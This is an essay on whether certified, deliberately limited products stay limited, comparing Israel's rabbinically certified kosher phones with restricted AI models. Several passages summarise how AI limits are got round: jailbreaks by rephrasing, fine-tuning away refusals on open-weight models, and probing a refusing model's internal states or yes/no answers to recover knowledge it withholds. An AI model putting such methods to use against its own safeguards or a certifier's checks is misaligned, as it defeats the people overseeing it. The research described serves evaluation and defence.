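# Can certified, deliberately limited AI products stay limited when users want more?

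## What a restricted product is and what a certificate promises

A restricted product deliberately does less than the full version available from its seller or the wider market. One example is a mobile phone that only makes calls. The engineering case study *Smartphones and Orthodox Judaism* describes phones for Orthodox Jews that lack even text messaging, because unmonitored texting might lead to romances the community would not approve of. Another example is a chatbot that will not discuss certain subjects. In 2023 Moishy Goldstein, a Hasidic rabbi from New York, launched Kosher.Chat, which works like ChatGPT but filters out content that contradicts Jewish teaching, as i24NEWS reported in *Check out Kosher.Chat, ChatGPT's Jewish-themed competitor*.

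Buyers of such products often cannot check the limit themselves, so they rely on a certifier, a body other than the maker that examines the product and publicly vouches that it meets a stated standard. Rabbis in Israel have certified phones for the Haredi, or ultra-Orthodox, public since the mid-2000s. Any such arrangement raises the questions of whether anyone can verify that the limit exists, whether it lasts once users want more than the product gives them, and who should do the vouching. These questions now apply to AI models too, because developers withhold some of their abilities to suit religious users, protect children, or keep hacking skills and knowledge of weapons out of general circulation.

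### Blocked and missing abilities

A seller who wants to keep a phone's owner off the web can leave the browser on the phone and add a filter. Browsing is then a blocked ability, meaning the phone could show a forbidden page but the filter stops it. The seller can instead remove the browser, as SafeTelecom did in KosherOS, its altered version of Android. The company's senior developer said in a 2021 interview for the case study that its phones use no filtering at all. Browsing is then a missing ability, meaning the maker removed the part it requires or never put it in.

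If a product lacks the part that an ability requires, a certifier can confirm the limit by checking that the part is absent. When the ability is present but blocked, the certifier has to test the block by attacking it, and a failed attack shows only that this tester did not get through with the time and techniques available. The ability is still intact behind the block, so a technique that someone finds next year may release all of it at once.

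The difference is harder to see with AI, and explaining why requires a few terms. A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Its developers train it instead of writing rules for its behaviour. During training, the program processes enormous amounts of text, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine what it will produce. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse certain requests, among other things, and other people can use it to undo that training.

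*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls a whole AI product, such as a chatbot, a system, meaning one or more models together with other components such as a chat interface. One common component is a classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks those in a forbidden category. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce something its safeguards should have blocked. Most people use models that run on a company's own computers, but the developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and change it.

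Nobody can inspect a language model and see that a part is gone. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, points out that a model that hides an answer and a model that never knew it can give the same wrong reply. To tell them apart, Dingeto adapts a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crame among plausible decoys and watches for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto gives the model a multiple-choice question and records the internal values it computes at each option. Using questions that the model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to conceal, Dingeto averages the difference between the values for the right option and those for the wrong ones. This average gives a direction, and on a new question, the option furthest along that direction counts as the one the model recognises.

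Dingeto then instructed eight models to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The method still picked out the right option 70 to 87% of the time, compared with 28 to 40% on questions the models could not answer and 25% for blind guessing. After unlearning, a kind of training that aims to suppress chosen knowledge, accuracy fell to the level for questions whose answers the model had never known. Dingeto acknowledges that a model trained specifically to evade the method can do so, and that light fine-tuning can bring back some of what unlearning took away. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) reports an extreme case of a block, in which a model told to withhold its answers never gave one, but a simple decoder reading its internal states recovered them all.

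A tester can sometimes find the same gap by changing the question. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, trained two copies of an open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to refuse questions about geography. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, which were of the type "What is the capital of Canada?" The researchers then had a weaker model propose candidates, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa, and asked the refusing models whether each one was the capital, yes or no. When the true answer was on the list, the refusing models favoured it 90.8% of the time, against 96.2% for the untouched model. This achieved little as an attack, since over all 159 questions it did no better than the weaker model's majority answer. But a certifier who asked only the direct questions would have recorded 159 refusals and might easily have concluded that the facts were gone.

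The two studies also differ on unlearning. In Dingeto's tests, RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal representation of the target material, removed the signs of recognition most completely. Proud and Fram applied RMU to geography facts, and even after their deepest edits, yes-or-no questions still drew out the true answer for every fact they evaluated. The models, the facts and the strength of the edits all differed, so the results may not contradict each other. But whether an ability appears to be missing evidently depends on the test, so a certifier who uses only one test should not be confident that the ability is gone.

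### Where a limit can sit

The most literal place to put a limit is the device itself. A phone with no camera can't take pictures, so an owner who wants them has to add a camera or get another phone. Leaving the browser out of the operating system is nearly as firm a limit. To install KosherOS, SafeTelecom has to unlock the phone's bootloader, the program that controls which operating system starts, using a code from the manufacturer, Motorola. A user who wanted an ordinary phone back would presumably have to go through a similar process in reverse.

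A limit can also sit in the network, between the device and what it reaches. For example, the operator may not carry text messages, or a filtering company may route all traffic through a server that blocks certain sites. To get around the limit, the user needs another connection, such as a different SIM card or a neighbour's wifi, or a service that arrives through a channel the network allows. *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026), an investigation for the Israeli news site Shomrim, describes how rabbis in the United States held an emergency meeting and decreed a day of fasting and prayer over telephone numbers that connect callers to an AI. The numbers work on every phone, including those with no internet access.

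Developers add a layer of software around an AI model. This layer gives the model standing instructions along with the user's words, and uses classifiers to check what goes in and what comes out. Users sometimes get forbidden output just by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the model is open-weight, users can avoid the layer entirely by running the weights without it.

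Limits that come from training are part of the model's weights, so they remain wherever the model runs. If a developer has trained a model to refuse, a user can try a jailbreak or, with access to the weights, fine-tune the refusals away. Researchers have tried to make open-weight models resist this, but the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites work that reversed such protections by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Leaving the knowledge out from the start works better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering text about biological hazards out of the original training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning as protections added after training did. A user can still teach such a model the missing subject, but this is harder than removing refusals and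 takes suitable material and computing power.

A community can restrict AI use through social rules, without any technology. According to Spiriton, leaders of Ger, a Hasidic movement, barred their followers from any dialogue with an AI model on their phones. They also barred software that allows free conversation, even for followers who need it to earn a living, but allowed limited, filtered use of tools that produce technical output. A person can get around such a rule just by going unnoticed or no longer caring about the consequences.

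When one person gets around a product's limits, how easily others can do the same depends on the method. Fitting a new part unlocks only one phone. Other people can copy the wording of a jailbreak within minutes, at least until the company notices. Anyone who strips the limits from an open-weight model can upload the altered copy for everybody else.

### Blocklists and allowlists

A restricted product can use a blocklist, which forbids only named things, or an allowlist, which permits only named things. A blocklist can work tolerably well on a basic phone. The kosher phones in the case study can block sex lines and dating services because telephone numbers change slowly and a fairly central directory lists them. The web has neither advantage, and the case study concludes that users easily bypass web filters.

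KosherOS uses an allowlist. It has no Google Play store, only SafeTelecom's own app stores, seven of them at the time of the case study, and apps outside these stores are unavailable. This approach also blocks harmless content. Customers asked for Spotify, which carries a lot of Jewish music, but the developer refused because some of the album art and videos were inappropriate. An allowlist can still leave gaps. Many approved apps open a small built-in browser to display their terms of service, and users could sometimes click through from that page to Google and the rest of the internet. SafeTelecom had to disable these browsers in the operating system.

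A chatbot that declines certain subjects works from a blocklist, but a subject can't be listed the way a phone number or web address can, because people can raise it in any words and approach it gradually. A developer could instead limit the chatbot to approved questions and prepared answers, but that would remove much of the reason for having one.

### Getting round a limit, and going elsewhere

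Spiriton's team tried ChatGPT at a computer centre in Bnei Brak that serves Haredi residents who have no computer at home. The centre's computers use the strictest level of filtering, and the filter's maker inserts its own instructions directly into the AI. Within a few minutes the chatbot was discussing sexual orientation and theologies that rule out a supreme being. Getting a restricted product to do what its limit forbids, as happened here, is called circumvention.

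David, a 32-year-old from one of Israel's larger Haredi communities, told Spiriton that several of his friends had dropped the stricter filters because these interfered with their work. They switched to a less restricted product rather than bypassing the filters. This is substitution, which also covers people who keep the restricted product and use another one alongside it.

An examiner can look for circumvention in the product but not for substitution, so a filter may pass every test and restrain nobody. If David's friends are typical, reducing circumvention can also increase substitution, because measures that make a filter harder to get round can make it more annoying to use, which gives people a reason to leave.

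Whether a product stays limited depends largely on who wanted the limit. An adult who buys a phone without games because games distract him has chosen his own limit. SafeTelecom also lets schools decide which apps their students may have, and those students have a limit imposed on them. People who choose a limit usually have a reason to help it work, and a lapse may be only a brief loss of resolve. Someone under an imposed limit may look for a way around it from the first day. Many cases fall in between, since a person can sincerely accept a community's rule and still resent it at work, and people change their minds about limits they chose.

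### The parts of a certificate

A draft standard on assessment schemes from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines certification as attestation by a third party, one that is independent of the product's provider and has no user interest in the product. Strictly applied, this definition would exclude some bodies that are commonly called certifiers. The draft treats organisations that represent users as second parties, so a committee of rabbis acting for the families who will carry the phones looks more like a second party than a third. Such a committee can still examine a product and vouch for it, but it has an interest in the result.

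A working certificate starts from a standard, the written requirement that the product has to meet. ISO/IEC recommend stating requirements as results, with limiting values and tolerances where relevant, in wording that different examiners will apply in the same way. "Has no browser" easily meets this recommendation, but a chatbot certifier would have to do a lot of work to make "does not discuss improper subjects" meet it.

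The certifier then gathers evidence by testing or inspection, reviews it and decides whether to certify the product. (How many failed attacks are enough for a tester to call a limit sound is a separate statistical problem.) If the certifier approves the product, it issues a mark, which may be a label, a paper certificate or an entry in a public list. ISO/IEC advise covering the use of the mark in a legally enforceable agreement. Without one, a maker could keep printing the mark after the certificate had lapsed.

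Surveillance, the ISO/IEC term for continuing supervision, means repeating the checks so that the certification mark stays accurate. It matters most when the product can change over time or when somebody has an incentive to lower standards, and AI products tend to meet both conditions. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) lists ways in which AI is harder to certify than the more stable goods for which the practice developed. Developers revise their systems gradually. User feedback and deliberate attacks can change a system's behaviour. Outputs are often probabilistic, so a single result is weak evidence. A certification scheme therefore has to specify how much a developer may change a product before its certificate stops applying.

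Finally, the certifier can penalize violations by suspending or withdrawing the mark, and a scheme may also allow for a product recall or public warning. How much the penalty hurts the seller depends on whether buyers insist on the mark.

People easily confuse a certificate with a declaration, an audit or a legal licence. ISO/IEC call a maker's promise about its own product a declaration, even if an outside consultant does the checking under the maker's control. An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with a standard or policy. It can supply evidence for a certificate, but it may also end in a report that nobody outside the company reads. A legal licence is a permission from the state, and acting without it is unlawful. A certificate has no such force unless a law or contract provides it, and according to the draft, its assurance is not in itself a legal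 guarantee. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's group adds that people often mistake certification of an organisation's management system for certification of its product.

Supervision and penalties depend on someone still having access to the product. A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, update its safeguards, cut off an abuser or shut the model down. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, observe that the developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. They add that an evaluation of the original model does not carry over to modified versions. If a certifier withdraws its mark from an open-weight model, every copy will keep working.

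## How Israel's kosher phones are built, certified and enforced

A mobile phone, unlike a downloaded AI model, depends on a network. Israel's mobile network operators have agreed to serve kosher phones on terms set by rabbis. The Rabbinical Committee for Communications, which certifies the phones, first won those terms in 2005 by organising the buying power of the Haredi public.

### How the committee won over the carriers

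An earlier arrangement required less of the carriers. In 2002 they began selling content that subscribers could access from their handsets, and Haredi rabbis found some of it deeply offensive. A Haredi organisation, Mishmeres Hakodesh Vehachinuch, asked the carriers to let customers block it. Cellcom wrote a program that did this for subscribers to one of its plans, and Pelephone and Orange followed. *Chareidi Customers Switch to Kosher Cell Phone Plans* (2002), an article in the online Haredi weekly Dei'ah veDibur, reports that thousands of customers switched plans within weeks.

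By the autumn of 2004 the rabbis wanted stricter controls. Heads of yeshivas, academies where young Haredi men study Torah, told Rabbi Yosef Shalom Eliashiv, one of the most senior Haredi authorities, that phones had become more destructive than the internet. In October, as Kahn reported in *Rabbinical Committee Set Up to Fight Cell-Phone Pitfalls* (2004), leading rabbis announced a five-member committee. Several members sat on rabbinical courts that also certify food. The committee had the power to decide which companies Haredim could subscribe to, which devices and upgrades they could use, and what anyone could advertise to them.

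The rabbis worried most about young people and about what phones would soon be able to do. Phones already let young men and women make contact in secret, and third-generation networks could carry pictures and video, including pornography. In Fox News' 2006 report *Israeli Company Markets Kosher Cell Phone*, Jacob Weinroth, the lawyer who negotiated for the rabbis without charge, described a wider fear that phones would bring in commercials, gambling and dating. He said the community wanted to keep its phones but keep this commercial world out.

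The committee began by banning phone advertisements from the Haredi press until the carriers offered a solution. In November its members, including Shraga and Friedman, also advised the public to put off buying or upgrading phones and signing up for plans. The carriers therefore stood to lose sales while the negotiations lasted.

At first only Mirs Communications, a Motorola subsidiary, agreed. As the smallest of Israel's four carriers, it presumably had a lot to gain from a new group of customers. Under the contract described in Kahn's *New "Kosher" Cell Phones Free of Content Services* (2005), Mirs promised to mark every kosher phone with a special seal and give all of them numbers beginning with the same digits. The rabbis then ruled that anyone who needed a mobile phone could own and use only the approved device. Yeshiva students and girls in religious schools were to have no mobile phone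 at all.

A sales force of 80 men and 10 women from Haredi neighbourhoods sold the phones door to door and spread the word in synagogues and wedding halls. By the summer Mirs had sold more than 20,000, according to Fox News, in a community with at least 180,000 mobile users. Kahn wrote in *Vaadas HaRabbonim LeInyonei Tikshores Approves Additional Cell Phone Models* (2005) that the other carriers had almost completely stopped marketing to Haredim. He may have overstated the effect of the advertising ban, because he was writing for the Haredi press, which had taken part in it. But by then Cellcom and Pelephone had accepted the committee's terms and obtained their own certification.

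Kosher phones had about 190,000 users three years after the launch, according to *עמותת וועדת הרבנים לענייני תקשורת* (רפפורט, 2020), Sharon Rapoport's policy paper to Israel's communications minister about the committee. By 2020 they had 411,000, or roughly 36% of the Haredi population.

### The first dispute over a certified limit

Reporting on the launch, Kahn assured readers that the three Mirs models could never connect to content services. Five months later, according to Globes' *Cellcom, Pele-Phone to market "kosher" cellphones* (2005), the committee was claiming that people could breach the barriers in the Mirs handsets it had approved.

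The fault may have come from how the carriers produced the phones. In 2004 the committee had learned that manufacturers no longer made simple phones, because content services were so profitable, but that companies could easily limit existing devices to conversation. A phone adapted this way might still contain a browser, disabled by a software setting that anyone who found it could reverse. Browsing would then only be blocked, although buyers had heard that the phones lacked it. The year after the complaint, Fox News described Mirs phones as having special hardware to prevent upgrades and the sharing of chips with other handsets, which may have been added to fix the fault.

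Mirs kept its certification anyway. Dei'ah veDibur's *Important Public Announcement* (2005), published about two weeks after the Globes report, included three Motorola models with the Mirs prefix in the committee's list of approved phones. In the notice, the committee stated that experts had checked the listed models and no others, but it did not name the experts or describe their checks. It also did not say what had been wrong with the Mirs handsets or whether anyone had fixed it. The committee asked the public to report any "hitches or mishaps" to its phone centre, so it was relying partly on users to find faults that its experts had missed.

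### What each layer stops

A kosher phone makes and receives calls and does very little else. It has no text messaging, internet access, camera or games and, according to Rapoport, no music player. Features that work offline have to be removed from the handset itself, because a carrier can't stop someone from taking a photograph or playing a film from a memory card.

Few buyers could tell a properly stripped handset from an ordinary one with its menus hidden. The approved phones therefore carry a stamp, and the first Mirs models also displayed a special image at startup to guard against imitations, as Levinson and Klian reported in *Kosher phone*. A parent or teacher can recognise the stamp without understanding software. It shows that the committee approved the model, but not whether anyone has since tampered with that particular phone.

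Shops are the obvious place for such tampering, and for selling uncertified phones to people who want certified ones. Mirs first sold its phones door to door, but the committee's notice of September 2005 restricted sales of approved phones to designated points of sale, and rabbis later tightened their supervision of sales. A Bnei Brak shop owner interviewed in Dei'ah veDibur's *The Importance of Kosher Cell Phones in Israel* (2017) counted about 25 supervised shops on a published list, up from three before the rabbis published a letter telling people to buy only from supervised shops.

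A certified phone also needs a kosher line, a mobile subscription that covers only voice calls and has a number from a reserved range. Even if someone restores the browser on a kosherphone, the subscription provides no mobile data. The line's SIM, the removable chip that identifies a subscriber to the network, is supposed to work only in certified phones. Subscribers can keep their number when they switch carriers only if they stay on a kosher plan, a rule the government later tried to change.

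Each carrier has its own number ranges for kosher phones. In 2005 the committee listed 057-31 for Mirs, 050-41 for Pelephone and 052-76 for Cellcom, each with room for 100,000 subscribers. Dei'ah veDibur reported that Cellcom filled its range first and arranged to open another, 052-71, with the committee's approval. In January 2026, Biegeleisen's *All About Kosher Numbers*, a customer guide from the reseller Cellular Israel, listed fourteen ranges at eight companies.

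A phone limited to voice calls can still reach a sex line, so the carriers also block outgoing calls to numbers on the committee's list. In 2006 the list had more than 10,000 entries, mostly sex lines, dating services and the like, and a team of rabbinical overseers kept it up to date. By 2019 the head of one phone company put the total at over 1.2 million. Rapoport says the committee sometimes blocks large ranges of numbers at once, which would help explain the increase.

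The list matters more than it would elsewhere because Haredim use the telephone for much of what other people do online. Rapoport describes hundreds of recorded lines that offer news, weather, bus times, Torah lessons and business updates, and others where relatives leave messages for one another. The list can separate the lines that the rabbis accept from those they reject, which no change to the handset could do. But it works only after the committee has heard of a number, and it has no effect on what two people say in a private call.

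Descriptions other than The Forward's *Kosher Tech* agree that users can call any number the committee hasn't blocked. *Kosher Tech* reported that kosher phones could call only one another. That would have been a very strict allowlist, and the committee's blocklist would have had no purpose.

The system depends on contracts between the committee and the carriers. Without them, a carrier could start selling a new model or service on kosher lines and undermine the earlier checks. The carriers agree to block any number the committee finds improper on every line in the kosher range, and the committee enters these numbers through a direct link to their systems. Subscribers agree to the blocking in their own contracts. The carriers pay the committee an initial sum and a further fee for each kosher subscriber. The committee can also threaten to withdraw its approval. In 2013, carriers told Ynet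 that the committee was threatening to cancel the service if they opened access to certain helplines (*'Kosher phone' blocks crisis hotlines*).

A contract binds only the company that signs it, so the committee has had to look for other routes into the same phone, such as international calls. In 2005 it reached an agreement with Xfone-018, an international carrier, to block improper numbers abroad. The company also developed a calling card with the same restrictions for students, who often had to use public phones at their yeshivas and seminaries.

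### Why the rabbis banned texting

The rabbis' fear of outside content largely explains the internet ban. The texting ban is more puzzling, since text messages don't need the internet and Haredi life revolves around reading and writing. To investigate the texting ban, Rosenberg, Blondheim and Katz interviewed Haredi activists who campaigned against mobile phones and analysed online discussions among community members (*It's the text, stupid!*, 2019).

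They found that the activists saw improper content and texting as separate threats. Improper content comes from outside and weakens the boundary between the community and everyone else, while texting within the community makes it harder to monitor what members do with one another and to govern how information spreads among them.

Suppose a yeshiva student and a young woman both have kosher lines. They can call each other, because the committee has no reason to put either number on its list. But they have to find a time when both can talk, and a parent or roommate may overhear them. With text messages, they could carry on a courtship at the family dinner table. People could just as easily text a complaint about a rabbi from phone to phone. A filter for indecent language would catch neither, because the rabbis object to the private exchange itself, however innocent its wording. Removing texting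 altogether prevents both, at least on that phone.

The Forward's *IDF Gets Text Savvy for Emergency Situations* gives a simpler explanation for the ban on texting, which is that the rabbis mainly feared flirting. It also notes that the ban kept kosher phones from receiving the emergency texts the army was testing. In *Why Are Haredim Forbidden to Use SMS?* (אברהם), an answer on his website, Rabbi Michael Abraham argues that the prohibition has no basis and that the rabbis who signed it had never seen what they were forbidding.

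Abraham could be right about how the texting ban began even if Rosenberg and colleagues are right about why it has lasted. They interviewed committed campaigners, who may have worked out better reasons for the ban than the original decision-makers had. The rabbis did not need a fully developed case against texting to settle on a calls-only phone in 2005, and that choice removed texting along with every other function except calls.

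### Enforcement by neighbours and schools

The reserved number ranges let people with no technical knowledge enforce the rules. Anyone who receives a call from a kosher line, or reads its number on a form, can recognise it from the first few digits. Rapoport compares the kosher phone to an identity tag and notes that some schools won't register a child unless the parents show that they own one.

Religion News Service's 2022 report *Israel's new policy on 'kosher cellphones' is an abomination for Haredi rabbis* describes a wider set of sanctions. Parents without an approved number cannot enrol their children in school. A man who uses an unapproved phone doesn't count towards the minyan, the ten men required for public prayer. Families with smartphones have trouble arranging marriages for their children. Haredi media may not carry advertisements that direct customers to ordinary phone numbers,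 which gives businesses that want Haredi customers a commercial reason to get a kosher line.

The report presents these as general rules, but practice probably varies between communities, and Rapoport writes only of some schools. Even so, a parent may not want to test how strict a particular school is. The sanctions also affect people who didn't choose the phone. A daughter can lose a school place or a marriage match because her father has a smartphone.

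Rabbis have given such penalties a basis in religious law. In *The smartphone and its punishment*, Rosenberg and Blondheim (2021) examine decrees against smartphone users and describe the strategy as social distancing, in which the community keeps away from offenders. The campaign escalated as more Haredim acquired mobile phones. Some enforcement has had no legal form. Religion News Service reported that attackers had wrecked several shops selling smartphones near Mea Shearim, a Haredi neighbourhood of Jerusalem, and assaulted customers.

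*Do mobile phone numbers have politics?* (2025) analysed 1,905 posts that members of a Haredi online forum wrote after the government announced its plan to loosen the number rules. The posters treated phone numbers as instruments of economic, political and cultural power. Forum users are hardly typical of those who obey the rabbis most strictly, but they have good reason to think about how the system identifies them.

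A kosher phone number is weak evidence of how someone lives. It proves that a person has a kosher line, but a school that checks it can't tell whether the person also has a second phone. The school would learn a little more by looking at the handset, though a parent can choose which handset to bring.

### Moving a kosher SIM to an ordinary phone

If a man moves the SIM from his kosher phone to an ordinary smartphone, the stripped-down handset and its certification stamp no longer affect him, and his first obstacle is the network.

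Every mobile phone has an IMEI, a serial number that it sends to the network, and the first digits identify the model. Cellular Israel tells customers to compare these digits with a list of certified phones in Biegeleisen's *Israeli phones and Phones that work with Cellular Israel's Israeli sim cards*. The carriers evidently make a similar comparison, and if they find a kosher SIM in an uncertified phone, they may lock the SIM and the customer will need a new one.

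Carriers may not always lock a kosher SIM that is put in a non-kosher phone. One of Biegeleisen's guides warns that the SIM "will lock" and the other that it "may". A third page from the reseller, Cellular Israel's *Why does my phone stop working in some places?*, addresses kosher customers who have lost service after connecting to a foreign network near the border. It advises them to put the SIM in a non-kosher phone until it finds a signal, then move it back. Following this advice would leave them with a locked SIM if carriers always locked it at once. Some shops have also sold uncertified handsets that accept kosher lines, known as "kosher-supporting" phones.

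If the SIM keeps working, the man has a smartphone with a kosher number. The carrier still blocks mobile data, text messages and calls to the numbers on the committee's list, because it applies these limits to the line, whichever phone he uses. But he can now take photographs and play music. On unfiltered wifi, he can also use the open internet and any messaging app, since that traffic does not pass through the carrier.

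His number hasn't changed, so the school and the neighbours will keep treating him as a kosher phone owner unless somebody sees his phone.

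## How users got around kosher phones and how the rules changed

A man who wants a smartphone but fears losing his kosher line can buy a second phone with its own line and keep the certified phone, unaltered, for calls. Other people have bought uncertified handsets that accept a kosher line, or altered certified handsets, but second phones come up most often in interviews and Haredi commentary.

### Second phones

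Some Haredim carry a smartphone as well as a kosher phone, and they joke about reaching into the wrong pocket, according to Tzarich Iyun's *What's Kosher About Kosher Phones?* (2022), an essay on a Haredi opinion site. Work is a common reason for the second phone. In Religion News Service's *Israeli policy on 'kosher cellphones' outrages Haredi rabbis* (2022), Dovid, a 58-year-old estate agent, said that he revered his rabbis but couldn't do his job without a smartphone. Banking is another reason, because banks text customers a login code and some kosher phones can't receive texts. Shlomit, a mother of eight, told Religion News Service that many women had two phones. She was talking about domestic violence, and the committee had blocked support lines for victims.

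Haredim who also own a smartphone keep their kosher phone because the smartphone can't replace it. Schools ask for a kosher number, and many who switch to a smartphone when they start a job or a degree keep the old phone as a sign that they belong.

Nobody has a reliable count of second phones. *You Think We are in the Stone Age* (Chudner, Drach-Zahavy and colleagues, 2024) explains that there are no formal statistics on Haredi smartphone use because it is largely secret. For this study of online medical appointments, a Haredi research assistant interviewed 22 Haredi women and heard about people keeping one device for Haredi settings and another for work and personal use. She judged that more than half of the women owned a smartphone. But all 22 had jobs, and the researchers recruited them in playgrounds and through referrals, so the proportion may be quite different among Haredi women in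 general.

The Tzarich Iyun essay makes the stronger claim that two phones are practically the norm in some very respectable communities. It cites official data showing that 87% of residents of Beit Shemesh, a city with a large Haredi population, own two or more mobile devices. This figure includes non-Haredi residents and doesn't show what kinds of devices people own. It may also refer to households rather than individuals, since many residents are small children.

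*Haredi Fundamentalism in the State of Israel* says, without giving a source, that one third or more of Haredim get around the kosher phone norm. That is close to the 30% who had mobile internet in 2020, but by then rabbis had permitted some people to have it, so the 30% includes people who weren't getting around the norm.

### Uncertified and altered handsets

A person who uses a kosher line in an uncertified handset that accepts it needs only one phone and one number. In the 2017 article in Dei'ah veDibur, a follower of Rabbi Aharon Leib Shteinman told him that some people still bought these handsets because certified phones had cost at least 100 shekels more, and because some buyers wanted a camera and a music player.

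The shop owner in the article had sold such handsets, and when they came in for repair he could see what people had done with them. Sometimes he realised that the user must have been the son or daughter of the phone's owner. One father nearly fainted when he heard this, because his son, a student at a leading yeshiva, had recently begun to lapse from religious life. Even if the son had no phone of his own, he could borrow his father's.

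No one seems to have published sales figures for these handsets. They were probably common in Bnei Brak, given how few of its shops had rabbinical supervision before the rabbis' campaign. But the article came from a rabbinical committee that was campaigning against the handsets and had reason to exaggerate both the problem and the campaign's success.

Reports of altered phones date back to the first kosher phones. In April 2005 the chief executive of Mirs, Avraham Bourstein, responded to media stories that people could easily connect its new phones to the internet. He said Mirs technicians had tracked down the phone behind the stories and found that someone had replaced its hardware with parts from a stolen test device (Kahn, 2005, *Scheme to Undermine Kosher Cell Phones Uncovered*). He also said the phone didn't display the committee's seal at startup, which approved phones did. Bourstein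 may have been right about that phone, but he had an obvious interest in blaming fraud, and later that year the committee itself complained that people could breach Mirs handsets.

Heller's *Rabbis want cell phone stores supervised* describes several incidents in which shop workers in Haredi neighbourhoods sold unauthorised devices or tampered with phones that looked kosher so that customers could browse the web. The committee wanted the Eda Haredit, a prominent Haredi organisation, to send inspectors to the shops. Some committee members objected to the expense and thought that the existing supervision and a boycott of offenders were enough. Street posters claimed that many shops were altering phones for yeshiva students, but Heller attributes the posters to interested parties and gives no count.

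An American case shows how a certifier may respond when it finds a gap itself. In July 2013 Star-K, a Baltimore agency that mainly certifies food, approved a phone that worked with SIM cards from many countries. Its developer, Hage, had spent nine months writing software to make texting and internet access impossible. An experienced hacker would find the software "extremely difficult" to get around, according to VINnews (2013), but Star-K said only that it made restoring texting and the internet "reasonably difficult", in questions and answers published by The Yeshiva World.

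Five months later Star-K withdrew the certificate, announcing in its *2013 Alerts* (2013) that a "complicated and costly procedure" could give users limited internet access. It still considered the phone very effective and told existing owners that nearly all of them would be unable to get online. Star-K evidently expected a certified phone to keep even a determined user offline, although it had never promised that much when describing the software. The withdrawal warned new buyers but did not change the phones already sold.

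### The first approved smartphones

Haredi rabbis in Israel responded to the demand for smartphones partly by changing the standard. According to Al-Monitor (2016), a news site that covers the Middle East, smartphones had spread half-secretly, first among people who went out to work and needed email and instant messaging, and then among people who did not need them. Al-Monitor dates the first kosher smartphone to 2012. The Forward's *Kosher Smart Phone Arrives as Ultra-Orthodox Tech Taboo Shifts* covered the October 2013 launch of the best-documented early models.

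One kosher smartphone came from the phone company Rami Levy Communications, which opened new LG Nexus 4 handsets and disabled web browsing. The company's manager said nobody could reverse the change. Owners could send texts and emails and choose from about 600 approved apps, including banking, navigation and medical appointments but not secular news. To get the phone, a customer had to explain in writing why he needed it and name a rabbi who approved. The company's own rabbis then decided whether to trust him. They accepted work-related reasons, rejected recreational ones and turned away young yeshiva students.

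The Rabbinical Committee dismissed that phone and approved a rival called the Mugan, Hebrew for "protected". The Mugan had the same restrictions and also couldn't make or receive calls, apparently so that people would use it only during working hours. Anyone who bought one still needed another phone for calls. The committee had in effect certified a second phone, so owning two is not in itself a sign of disobedience.

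Only a year earlier, Rabbi Chaim Kanievsky, one of the most respected Haredi authorities, had compared the destructive power of smartphones to that of weapons. Baruch Shapira, a rabbi who supported the Mugan, told The Forward that the rabbis had not given in. He said an approved alternative would make iPhones less attractive. Amiram Golan, who studied Haredi society at the Jerusalem Institute for Israel Studies, thought the public had pushed the rabbis into allowing an alternative by not observing the ban. He described them as practical men who know they can't keep a rule the public can't bear. Both could be right, since permitting an alternative is a sensible response when people have begun to ignore a ban.

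In 2014 Kanievsky and another leading rabbi, Karelitz, permitted filtered mobile internet for earning a living. *Haredi Society and the Internet*, a 2022 analysis from the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, describes the resulting phones as limited to email, WhatsApp and websites that rabbis had approved. WhatsApp is a surprising inclusion because it carries the same private written exchanges that made texting dangerous, according to the activists Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed. The rabbis seem to have accepted that risk for working adults while keeping texting off the basic kosher phone.

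Large manufacturers then entered the market. JNS's *Samsung Offers New ‘Kosher’ Smartphone* reports that Samsung and the Israeli company Askan released filtered versions of several Galaxy models with one rabbinical judge's approval, while another endorsement was pending.

### How much of the growth the permission caused

The share of Haredim using mobile internet rose from about 15% before the 2014 permission to about 30% by 2020, according to INSS, citing Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics. INSS attributes the increase to people taking up what their rabbis had newly allowed. The timing fits, and some people who follow rabbinic rulings closely must have been waiting for this one. But the 30% includes people with filtered and unfiltered phones, using them for work or leisure, so we can't tell from it how many of the new users kept to the terms of the permission.

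Surveys also show no sign of a sudden jump in smartphone ownership after 2014. Israel National News and The Jewish Press (2016) reported an Israel Internet Association survey in which 21% of Haredim had smartphones. Together with the bureau's figures, this suggests that ownership grew by about three percentage points a year up to 2016 and slightly over two a year afterwards. The comparison is rough because the two organisations asked different questions, but the growth looks more like a steady climb than a response to a single ruling.

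Overall internet use among Haredi adults hardly changed around the time of the ruling. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, put it at 43% in 2012–13, 42% in 2014–15 and 43% in 2016–17. It then rose to 54% in 2018–19 and 68% in 2021–22. Mobile use could still have grown between 2012 and 2017 if people who already had a computer added a phone. But most people who came online for the first time did so well after the ruling.

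Other causes fit this later growth better. Regev and Miletzky (2025), in the Institute for Strategy and Haredi Policy's *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, point to the demands of jobs and degree courses, essential services moving online, the pandemic, and the spread of filtered services, which the permission presumably encouraged by giving companies customers to build for. If Golan is right, the rabbis issued the permission partly because so many people already had smartphones. The permission probably caused part of the growth by making filtered phones respectable, but the data don't justify crediting it with all 15 points.

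### What the surveys count

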